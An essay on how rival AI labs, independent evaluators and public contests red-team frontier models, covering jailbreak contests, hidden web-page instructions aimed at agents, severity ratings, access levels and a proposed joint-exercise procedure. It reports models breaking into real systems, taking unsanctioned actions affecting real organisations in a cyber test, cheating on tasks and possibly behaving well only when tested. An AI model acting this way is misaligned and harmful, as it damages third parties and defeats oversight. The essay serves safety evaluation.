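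The argument that a model is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited gets weaker with each more capable model, and METR did not think Anthropic's other arguments were strong enough yet to replace it. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public report also made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not attack the models or repeat the report's tests, so they checked an argument, which is much less than an external challenge. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

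METR had much better access for a second review, about the risk that AI could speed up AI research too much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that Anthropic's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

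Anthropic had less to go on than before because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models. METR, an outside team with access to internal data, thought the models might already have crossed the threshold, and it published this view sixteen weeks after July 15. If crossing the threshold had triggered a duty to accept outside testing within 30 days, the deadline could have passed long before the public heard of any doubt.

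Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning very well either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

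METR (2026) had already judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of the risk from automated research as very low. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR's comments may well have prompted some of the revisions in the later version, and it expected Anthropic to update the public text to match.

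Early in 2026, METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents that the four companies were using internally, and the risk that such agents might operate outside their company's control. The four competitors accepted the same evaluator, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a joint exercise, but they did not test one another.

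### Incidents that came to light

Preparing material for outside reviewers can uncover problems before they read it. In July 2026, a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic later said the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

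METR did not discover the fourth incident, but Anthropic might have missed it for much longer if it had not had to prepare the transcripts for someone else. This benefit of outside review takes little extra effort and doesn't depend on the reviewer's skill.

The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately left it connected to the internet, which was normal in its cyber tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute published an account in August and no longer allows internet access by default. Anthropic published its own investigation of the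 model's behaviour in October.

METR has also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found gaps in it.

### Gray Swan's public contests

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, pays members of the public to break models. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, it has run 19 contests on a platform called the Arena since September 2024, and contestants have held 8.5 million conversations with 147 models and won more than $1 million. Contestants don't know which company's model they are attacking, so they can't favour or target a particular lab.

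In the first contest, people could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day, and some Chinese open models within minutes. The most successful contestant on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, quotes chief executive Matt Fredrikson as saying that labs have since made their models much more robust. Many contests now involve agents, and an attacker may have to hide instructions on a web page that an agent will read while doing something else. This takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Fredrikson says fewer people can do it.

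The public contest that ended on November 27, 2026 drew 4,508 people, who sent about 5.7 million messages to 26 models over twelve days. They broke a model 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. All of these successes came from 1,179 people, about a quarter of the contestants, who averaged about 133 each. Among the ranked models, attempts succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%).

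The best argument for opening a test to the public is that a small red team could miss a flaw that only a few unusually talented people can find. But a large contest may also include many people who add little except more messages to review.

Gray Swan uses the attacks from its contests to build private benchmarks, which it runs on new models. It has published 78 model reports. The table gives its results for three models released in November. In the first two columns, a lower figure means the safeguards are harder to break. The third column shows the share of runs in which a model cheated on an ordinary task.

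| Model | Chemical weapons, breaks per attempt | Biological weapons, breaks per attempt | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Even at a success rate of 1.4% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would have about a 76% chance of at least one success, though a lab might ban the account long before the hundredth. The benchmarks measure only how often a model gives help it should refuse, not uplift.

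Gray Swan is less independent of the labs than a volunteer would be. It sells pre-release testing to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI sponsored a $300,000 contest it launched in October. One advantage is that competing labs are already paying into a common fund for attacks on AI models, but a company that ranks its customers' products has a reason to avoid upsetting them. Keeping the models anonymous protects the contestants' judgement but does not remove that commercial interest.

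### Which findings made a difference

When a jailbreak works on a released model, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the developer missed the weakness or knew about it and accepted it. The fourth Claude incident is the clearest case of a lab missing a problem, because Anthropic acknowledged that its own search had failed to find it. METR's doubts about the early-warning threshold were instead a disagreement about what the evidence meant, and METR might be wrong.

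None of these testers has publicly shown that a finding delayed, restricted or cancelled a release. The changes on record were to other practices, with Anthropic widening its search for incidents and the AI Security Institute changing its rules on internet access. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5 but credited them to its own training methods and research, and GPT-5 was already out when the findings appeared.

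This may underestimate the testers' influence. Gray Swan also runs private contests for labs, sometimes on models without their safeguards, and participants sign non-disclosure agreements. A lab that fixed a flaw after such a contest would have little reason to announce it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. The labs were concerned about trade secrets, but readers may need the same information to judge a risk.

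On the published evidence, the public is best at finding ways around finished safeguards, because no other group has produced nearly as many attacks. Evaluators with good internal access are better placed to question whether a model has crossed a threshold. The case for testing by rival labs is still mostly theoretical. It assumes that rivals are unusually good at bringing out a model's full ability, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic really tried to do that in 2025. OpenAI ran its existing tests with minimal adjustments, and Anthropic's tools may have limited the performance of OpenAI's best models. Two months of using a competitor's API did not give the labs the knowledge they had gained from years of working with their own models, so rivals would probably need technical help from the developer to test its model properly.

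## How a joint red-team exercise would run

Rivals would have to agree on more than technical help from the developer before they attacked its model. The table lists the steps of the invented lab's exercise, in which two rivals and an independent evaluation group are the testers, and marks which steps have precedents. It assumes a neutral coordinator but doesn't specify who that would be.

| Step | Main choice | Precedent or proposal |
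| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Long warning or short | Labs notify governments of releases; notice to rivals is a proposal |
| Scope and threat models | Fixed list of risks or open search | Labs have done both since 2022 |
| Choice of teams | Developer or coordinator chooses | Developers have chosen; a neutral choice among rivals is a proposal |
| Separate work | Teams keep findings to themselves or share them daily | Proposal |
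| Pooled work | Teams meet, or only the coordinator sees everything | Proposal |
| Reproduction | Developer or neutral group repeats the attack | Routine in software security, tried in AI |
| Severity rating | Developer, testers or neutral panel decides | Common scale in software, drafts in AI |
| Repair | Narrow patch or broad one | Routine in both |
| Retest | Original finders or new testers | Tried in AI in 2026 |
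| Written conclusion | One agreed text or a text with dissents | Single reviewers have published; a joint text is a proposal |

### A finding without a procedure

In June 2026, one of the strongest AI models went offline for more than two weeks after another company found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic had released the model, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. The finding came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also makes its own models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told the Trump administration two days after the release, and that at least five other companies also called officials. The next day, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the model but gave no details of the threat. It then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable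 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off access for all users.

Anthropic complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem when it should have fixed it or paused access. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, blamed the lack of a standing process for checking and rating such findings. Under pressure, Anthropic, Amazon and the government then worked through several steps in the table, and access returned on July 1.

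### Notice and scope

The invented lab would first send the teams a notice stating the result that triggered the exercise, the lab's claims about its safeguards, and the exact version of the model to test. A long warning gives the teams time to prepare their tools, but also gives the lab time to tune the model against the attacks it expects. Freezing a copy of the model and its safeguards on the day of the notice would remove most of the lab's advantage.

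Somebody must also check the containment before any team runs a dangerous test, as the July break-in at Hugging Face made clear. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure.

To set the scope, the teams could start from the threat model behind the lab's capability evaluation. In the invented case, the threat is a novice making a pathogen and the barrier is laboratory skill, so a jailbreak that produces a frightening essay about plagues would be a minor finding.

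The teams also need to agree beforehand on what counts as a break. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) gives this advice for cybersecurity, where the same code can serve an attacker or a defender. The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about this. Amazon's researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. According to Anthropic, the researchers got into that margin but no further. They had beaten a safeguard, but nobody outside Anthropic had agreed to the boundary used to judge whether the results were dangerous.

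A fixed list of risks makes the teams' results comparable, while an open search may turn up a risk that nobody listed. According to the Frontier Model Forum, when OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-4, it started with a guess about which areas were most dangerous and adjusted as results came in. A joint exercise could similarly require each team to cover the list, then let it search freely for perhaps a quarter of its time.

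### Choosing the teams

Developers could choose the testers, since they know who is competent and can check who is trustworthy. But they could choose people who are unlikely to embarrass them. The coordinator could instead keep a list of qualified teams and pick some at random, and the developer could object to a team only for a stated reason, such as poor security.

Prize contests like those Kahn described can bring in thousands of people, which is too many for a confidential model still in training. They suit a later round, once the safeguards are finished. Strict secrecy can deter testers even when teams are small. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes a potential tester who was interested in an OpenAI biology bounty but thought that signing its non-disclosure agreement was "a lot to ask".

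Choosing teams that differ from one another matters more than choosing the best ones available, because a second excellent team with the same training and tools as the first may mostly find the same flaws.

### Why the teams should start apart

Suppose each team has a 60% chance of finding a given flaw. One team alone misses it 40% of the time. Two independent teams both miss it with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is 0.84. For n teams that each have a chance p, the formula is:

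chance that someone finds the flaw = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Three teams would find it with probability 0.94. A fourth would raise this only to 0.97, so any further money may be better spent on giving the three teams more time.

These figures are correct only if the teams miss flaws independently of one another. In practice, some flaws are hard for every team to find. Suppose half the flaws are easy and half are hard, and each team finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. A single team still finds 60% on average, but two teams together find only 75% and three find 83%. If all the teams used the same method and found the same flaws, the second and third would add nothing.

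Sharing notes from the start makes that last case more likely. If the rival that got past the invented lab's filter told the other teams that same afternoon, they would probably spend the next few days trying variations of its phrasing and neglect their earlier ideas. Working separately avoids this, though the teams would duplicate some work. Each team would keep its own time-stamped log and send findings only to the coordinator, who would pass on only emergencies, such as a hole in the containment.

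Teams that work separately may still use similar methods, because staff at frontier labs read the same papers and move between the same employers, and they may use similar models to automate attacks. To vary the methods, the coordinator could ask one team to rely on specialists working by hand, another on automated attacks and a third on long tasks with agents.

Two recent cases suggest that a new method can matter more than extra hours. CNAS recounts that in January 2026, one of Anthropic's defences survived more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests. In February the UK's AI Security Institute developed a stronger way to search for jailbreaks, and in April the institute took six hours to find a universal one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two defences were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but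 it is still a reason to doubt a finding of no jailbreaks when all the teams attacked in the same way.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

If the teams work separately, the overlap between their lists also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams missed. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

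Say one rival finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists (these numbers, like the others in this calculation, are invented). The first team found 4 of the second team's 10 flaws, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, then 12 is 40% of the total, and the total is 30:

estimated total = (12 × 10) / 4 = 30

The two teams together know of 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws. About 12 therefore remain.

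The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Both teams attacked the same model, and nobody repaired it between their tests.
- Finding a flaw did not make the other team more or less likely to find it.
- Within each team's search, every flaw was about equally easy to find.
- Somebody correctly decided which findings were the same flaw.

The last condition is harder to meet in AI than with fish. Two prompts can look different but exploit the same weakness, and if the coordinator counts them as two flaws, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the overlap. An overlap of three would have given a total of 40, and an overlap of five a total of 24.

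Similar teams make the estimate too low, because they tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Suppose a model has 20 easy flaws and 20 hard ones, and two teams each find half of the easy ones and a tenth of the hard ones. Each team finds 12 flaws, and on average about 5 of these are found by both, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 28, which would leave 9 flaws unfound, when the true number is 21. The calculation also leaves out flaws that no team could have found. For example, if a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, every team could miss the same problem.

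Dividing the work between the teams has the opposite effect. If one team attacks only biology safeguards and the other only cyber safeguards, they will have almost no findings in common, and the estimated total will be very large. To use the formula, both teams should therefore test the same safeguards.

If the rival teams have similar backgrounds, the result is best read as a minimum. It could still help the coordinator decide when to stop. In the first example, the teams have found 18 of an estimated 30 flaws, which is a good reason to give them another week. The count doesn't measure severity, though, and one universal jailbreak among the missing 12 would matter more than the other 11 together.

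### Pooling the work

Once the teams have submitted their separate logs, they can combine what they know. Modern safeguards have several layers. If one team has found a way past only the model's refusals and another has found a way past only the filter, combining their methods might produce a working attack.

The simplest arrangement is for the teams to meet, with the developer's engineers there to explain how the safeguards work. This is quick, but it gives rivals a close look at each other's attack methods. If the teams object to that, the coordinator can compare the logs privately and ask one team to try a particular combination of methods without saying where the idea came from. This would reveal less but be slower and probably less inventive, since good combinations tend to come from people talking to each other. The capture-recapture calculation must exclude anything the teams find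 after pooling.

### Reproducing a finding

Each finding should reach the coordinator as a written record of the exact inputs, model version, settings, output, and number of attempts and successes. Someone who had no part in the discovery then repeats the attack. Models respond differently from one run to the next, so a jailbreak that worked once may work half the time or once in 500 attempts, and those are very different problems.

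The developer can reproduce an attack fastest because it has the model and understands its safeguards, but it also benefits if the attack fails. A neutral group has no such interest but may need more time and help. A sensible rule would let the developer start on a repair as soon as it has reproduced an attack, but let only the neutral group declare that a finding could not be reproduced.

Testers should also try the same attack on other models. When Anthropic investigated Amazon's report, it found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight that it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code to exploit the one vulnerability. These comparisons supported Anthropic's view that the bypass had not given access to any of the model's special abilities. However, Anthropic had the most to gain from that conclusion, and it made the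 comparisons after the model was already offline.

CNAS wants the American government to do this routinely. Under its proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive each new jailbreak, reproduce it and its variants, test it on models across the industry, and rate its severity before deciding on a response.

### Rating severity

Software companies rate flaws on a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. AI companies had nothing comparable when officials had to judge Amazon's finding. Soon afterwards, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that it had been working on with partners. In November, the Frontier Model Forum also proposed a rating system (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

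On Anthropic's scale, raters score a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could get hold of it. The total determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Raters may raise the level afterwards if the total seems to understate the danger, for example because the flaw could be combined with another one. They may not lower it, so a developer can't argue for reducing a high score, although it could still give a low one initially.

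On this scale, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for how easily others could get it. This is reasonable when a company is deciding what to repair first. But nearly every finding in a joint exercise is confidential, so nearly every rating would be lower than if a criminal had found the same flaw. Raters should give a second score that assumes the technique has leaked.

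The other problem is that existing tools include rival models. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. In December 2021, this would have been serious if no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour would score zero. By the same logic, one lab with weak safeguards can lower the ratings of flaws in every other lab's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, reports that when four leading models were tested under identical conditions, two held and the other two each broke for less than $300. If attackers can get an ability that cheaply from one model, a jailbreak that releases it from another adds little. Scoring jailbreaks this way measures added risk correctly, but it could let all the labs excuse their flaws by pointing at each other.

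CNAS would also rate depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a long conversation or an extended task by an agent. Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI score the request and the response separately, so a dangerous request that gets a useless answer is a less serious finding than one that gets a working tool. Both ideas would fit fairly easily into Anthropic's scale. But the invented lab would need a different scale, because Anthropic's covers only cybersecurity and the lab's problem is biology.

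Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that labs now grade reports themselves, usually by rules that nobody else can see, and have an incentive to understate the findings. Testers who want credit have an incentive to overstate them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest allowing appeals to an independent expert. Senior management would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often this happens. A joint exercise could go further by having a neutral panel rate each finding from the start, without knowing which team submitted it. The panel would need specialists in the relevant field, because a persuasive laboratory protocol may contain an error that only a biologist would notice.

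### Repair and retest

The lab can block only the phrasing the rival found, or try to block everything like it. A narrow patch is quick and rarely gets in the way of ordinary users, but an attacker may get around it by changing a few words. A broad patch stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. After Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests than before.

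If the lab repairs flaws as teams report them, later teams test a different model from earlier teams, and the capture-recapture estimate fails. The lab could instead prepare repairs during the exercise and install them only in another copy of the model until the separate phase ends. If customers already use the model, the lab should repair critical flaws in the public version at once.

The severity of a flaw should determine the deadline for fixing it. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has found that labs listen to its reports but dispute how serious the flaws are, choose their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. A joint exercise could set a deadline for each severity level in advance, such as two days for a critical flaw and a month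 for a low-severity one.

The testers who found an attack know it best and can quickly try variations of it. New testers have no stake in whether the first finding holds up and may approach the repaired system differently. In the Fable 5 case, CAISI, a government centre, did the retest. Its researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, according to Anthropic's summary of their judgement.

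Testers should not rely on a high blocking rate alone, because an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic says the few answers its classifier missed would not be detailed enough to help an attacker, so testers have to read the answers that get through in a retest. The retest also has to include ordinary requests and count the refusal of a legitimate one as a failure, as Oathout and colleagues do. Otherwise, a lab could pass by making its model refuse nearly everything.

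### Flaws that several labs share

The phrasing that got past the invented lab's filter might also work on the rivals' models, and on models from companies that took no part. The rivals would learn this first because they took part in the exercise, and they could repair their own models while those other companies' models remained exposed.

The non-disclosure agreements that come with most reporting programmes make this worse. One exception is Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which requires no non-disclosure agreement and leaves people free to warn other companies. Some companies have no proper reporting channel. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

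Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has collected reports of software flaws, coordinated repairs among all the affected companies, and then published advisories. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for AI that would tell every affected lab and the relevant government bodies about a flaw at the same time, under an embargo long enough for repairs. In July 2026, researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that feeds reports about AI into CERT's process, but labs don't have to respond.

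The labs also share vulnerabilities with each other through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* dates its members' agreement to do so to March 2025. In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, among other things, and planned to try sharing with labs outside the Forum. It gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much members share.

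For a joint exercise, a reasonable order would be:

1. The developer and the coordinator learn of the flaw on the same day.
2. The coordinator tries it on other labs' models, within a few days.
3. Every affected lab, including those outside the exercise, and the responsible government agency get the same written record at the same time.
4. The public gets a general description once the repairs are in place or the embargo has run out.

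Telling the developer slightly earlier than the other labs gives it a chance to correct mistakes before an alarm goes out. Whether the government should hear earlier still is a harder question. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has suggested that developers might voluntarily brief agencies on preliminary red-teaming findings, and officials can't protect a hospital or a power grid from a danger they don't know about. But officials who get an unchecked finding may act on it, as they did in June. They could wait the few days that reproduction takes for most flaws, but they should hear immediately about one that somebody is already exploiting.

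Sending the attack to more recipients increases the chance of a leak. If each recipient independently had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of leaking it before the repairs were ready, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five recipients and about 33% with twenty. The coordinator could therefore send the full attack only to labs with vulnerable models, and a general warning to the rest. Models with published weights may have no effective repair, since anyone can keep running an old copy.

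### Rivals who go easy or exaggerate

Two labs that test each other repeatedly could tacitly agree not to look very hard. A lab that expects its rival to test its model next month has a reason to go easy on the rival's model today. If only two labs are involved, as in the arrangement The Information reported, nobody else would be able to notice.

Adding an independent team makes it riskier for rival labs to hold back. If the independent team found 12 flaws and each rival found two, the rivals would have to explain the difference. The coordinator could also ask a few of the developer's engineers to plant ten known flaws in a test copy. A team that normally finds 60% of such flaws would have only about a 1% chance of finding two or fewer, so a result that low would suggest a lack of effort. The planted flaws would have to resemble real ones, and the engineers would have to keep them secret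 from any friends at the rival labs.

Exaggeration is easier to catch, because a tester who claims a serious flaw has to produce it. In the Fable 5 case, it is not clear that Amazon exaggerated anything. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown the report, criticized the officials instead, telling Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents. They may have misread an accurate report, or somebody may have described it more dramatically by phone. A written record, a test on weaker models and a rating by people who worked for neither company would probably have settled within days whether the flaw justified taking the model offline.

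Reproducing findings doesn't catch every distortion. A rival can report many trivial flaws to keep the developer's staff busy, or hold back a real one until just before the planned release. Counting only findings that the panel rates above a minimum level would discourage trivial reports. The coordinator can check for delays by comparing the time-stamped log with the date of the report. None of these checks can prove that a team looked as hard as it could, so going easy on a developer is harder to prevent than distorted reporting.

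### The written conclusion

At the end, the coordinator writes down what the teams tested, for how long and with what resources, which flaws they found, which repairs passed the retest, and how many flaws probably remain. The coordinator should then answer the exercise's original question, whether the developer's safety claims survived the testing.

One agreed text is easier for a government or a board of directors to use. But it also gives every participant a veto over strong wording, so competitors will tend to settle on something bland, such as "the safeguards were found to be adequate". Letting any team attach a signed dissent, to which the developer can reply, avoids this and tells readers more. In the invented case, one rival might accept the repaired filter while the evaluation group objects that the retest lasted only three days.

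Signing the text would confirm only that it describes the exercise correctly. It would not clear the model to continue unless whoever set up the scheme had decided that it should.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the public should see as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in but wrote in a personal capacity, expects three benefits. Companies would learn in usable detail how their competitors handle risks. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, could help set standards. And everyone could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for labs to get away with hiring friendly ones.

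Cotra writes about the risk of people losing control of AI, and the argument is strongest there. With some editing, labs can usually publish a record of how an agent evaded a monitor. But publishing a jailbreak that produces instructions for a pathogen, or the instructions themselves, would help the people the safeguards are supposed to stop. The instructions remain dangerous after the lab has repaired its filter, and the jailbreak may still work on another developer's model.

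Much of the evidence from a joint exercise is of neither kind. The coordinator could publish each team's hours and budget, the number of flaws it found, the overlap between teams' findings, the severity ratings, the time each repair took and the results of the retest. Outsiders could then redo the capture-recapture estimate and see whether one team had found suspiciously little. An attacker would learn that some flaws remain, but would have assumed that anyway. Publishing these figures would preserve most of Cotra's third benefit and some of the second.

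The first benefit shrinks more, because a lab cannot copy a defence from a table of numbers. Cotra doubts that private sharing can make up for this, since companies have tried it and found it very difficult. The Frontier Model Forum's account is more positive. Both may be right, because a jailbreak is small, self-contained and easy to share, whereas details of how a company trains or monitors its models are among its most valuable secrets.

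Cotra also has a more basic objection to exercises meant to verify or disprove a lab's claims: the claims are currently too vague for either. A team can't refute a statement that risk is "low" if nobody has said what observation would count against it. The invented lab could avoid this by making claims such as "no tester will get a complete protocol past the filter within 200 hours". Labs know how to write such claims about filters, but mostly not about a model's motives. For motives, the teams would do better to follow Cotra's advice to focus on open investigation and publish what they can. METR's report on the break-in is a fair model for this, since it includes an appendix on its methods but omits its prompts and code.

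## Access, trade secrets and competition law

A lab can claim that no tester will get a complete protocol past its filter within 200 hours, but testers can disprove this only if they have the model for that long and permission to attack the filter. Better access improves the test, but it also lets a rival see more of what the developer wants to keep secret. Some kinds of cooperation between competitors may also be illegal.

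### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that people tend to group together as "access": what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have to test it.

With black-box access to a model, testers send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave each token, and usually the ability to fine-tune it. With white-box access, testers can examine and change all of the model's internal activity. Charnock and colleagues pair each depth of access with an amount of information to define three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The claims in the table are illustrations.

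| Level | Model access | Information | A claim outsiders could test | A claim they could not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusals and with filters on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, list of safeguards and their performance | "Known jailbreaks don't get past the filter" | "Retraining would not bring out a dangerous ability" |
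| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds the developer's test methods and settings | "The model stays below the threshold after fine-tuning on similar tasks" | "The model's internal activity shows no sign that it recognises tests" |
| AL3 | Adds all internal activity and direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full test reports and rules for staff access | "Suppressing test recognition does not change the model's behaviour" | "The model will behave well in situations nobody has tried" |

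An AL1 tester gets the model before release and can sample earlier checkpoints. Even this is more access than OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025, when they tested released models that still had their trained-in refusals. AL1 access is enough to find obvious jailbreaks or to show that a model has a dangerous capability, but not to rule one out.

Token probabilities, which come with AL2, can reveal abilities that rarely show up in a model's answers. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.1% to the correct one-word answer to a hazardous question. A black-box tester who samples 60 answers has about a 94% chance (0.999^60) of never seeing it, while an AL2 tester can read the 0.1% directly. This works only when the correct answer is short and the tester already knows it. It would not help much with a 15-hour attack on a network, because a great many sequences of actions could succeed.

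In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models. OpenAI has since agreed to let Goodfire, an interpretability company, analyse its models' internals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, so it may not be much evidence of how the company would treat a critic, let alone a competitor.

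All three levels assume at least 20 business days, which equals the invented lab's four weeks. Evaluators have often had much less time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests but can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Extra documents help little if evaluators don't have time to read them. Documents also can't replace model access, because they may not reveal a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers).

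Charnock and colleagues think labs could offer AL2 today without much security risk. But they were mostly considering independent evaluators, and a rival lab could make far more use of what it saw.

### "Appropriate" access in the EU's code

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code accepts three standards for this: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. The code is more specific about time and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

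The matching is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation. For instance, when outsiders monitor a model after release, the code requires signatories to give them the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues infer that outsiders who test the model before release should get at least as much, since the security risk is similar. That seems sensible, but a company could dispute it. They concede that the code leaves room for disagreement, and that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

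### OpenAI's terms for outside assessors

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out three principles for working with outside assessors: openness within the limits of confidentiality, deeper access when a test needs it, and payment that never depends on the result. It also includes extracts from the company's contracts, which require assessors to get written approval before they publish their work. Anything they produce with a model that is still unreleased on the planned publication date counts as OpenAI's confidential information. The company could therefore keep a finding secret if it shelved a model because assessors had found it too dangerous. Under one extract, most confidentiality duties end after two years, but those covering trade secrets last as long as the information remains a trade secret.

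OpenAI expanded on these principles in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants assessors to use grey-box access to attack its safeguards. OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that can be tested with evidence. A lab would get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could ask for redactions.

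*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, in which staff of Transluce, a non-profit research lab, work on OpenAI's premises. Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted version. Transluce can also say publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. This last term is worth copying because it helps readers decide how much to trust a report without revealing the confidential information.

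AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes further, asking that evaluators have full editorial control, no other significant business with frontier labs, and no frontier lab among their owners. A rival lab's team would fail the ownership condition, so it could red-team a model but not serve as its independent evaluator.

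OpenAI's 2025 post also gives a good reason to invite rivals. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, the company fine-tuned them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it, because few organisations except major AI labs had the infrastructure and expertise. The reviewers' feedback changed OpenAI's final procedure, but they could not run an independent check. Rival labs have the infrastructure and expertise to do so.

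### What a rival could take away

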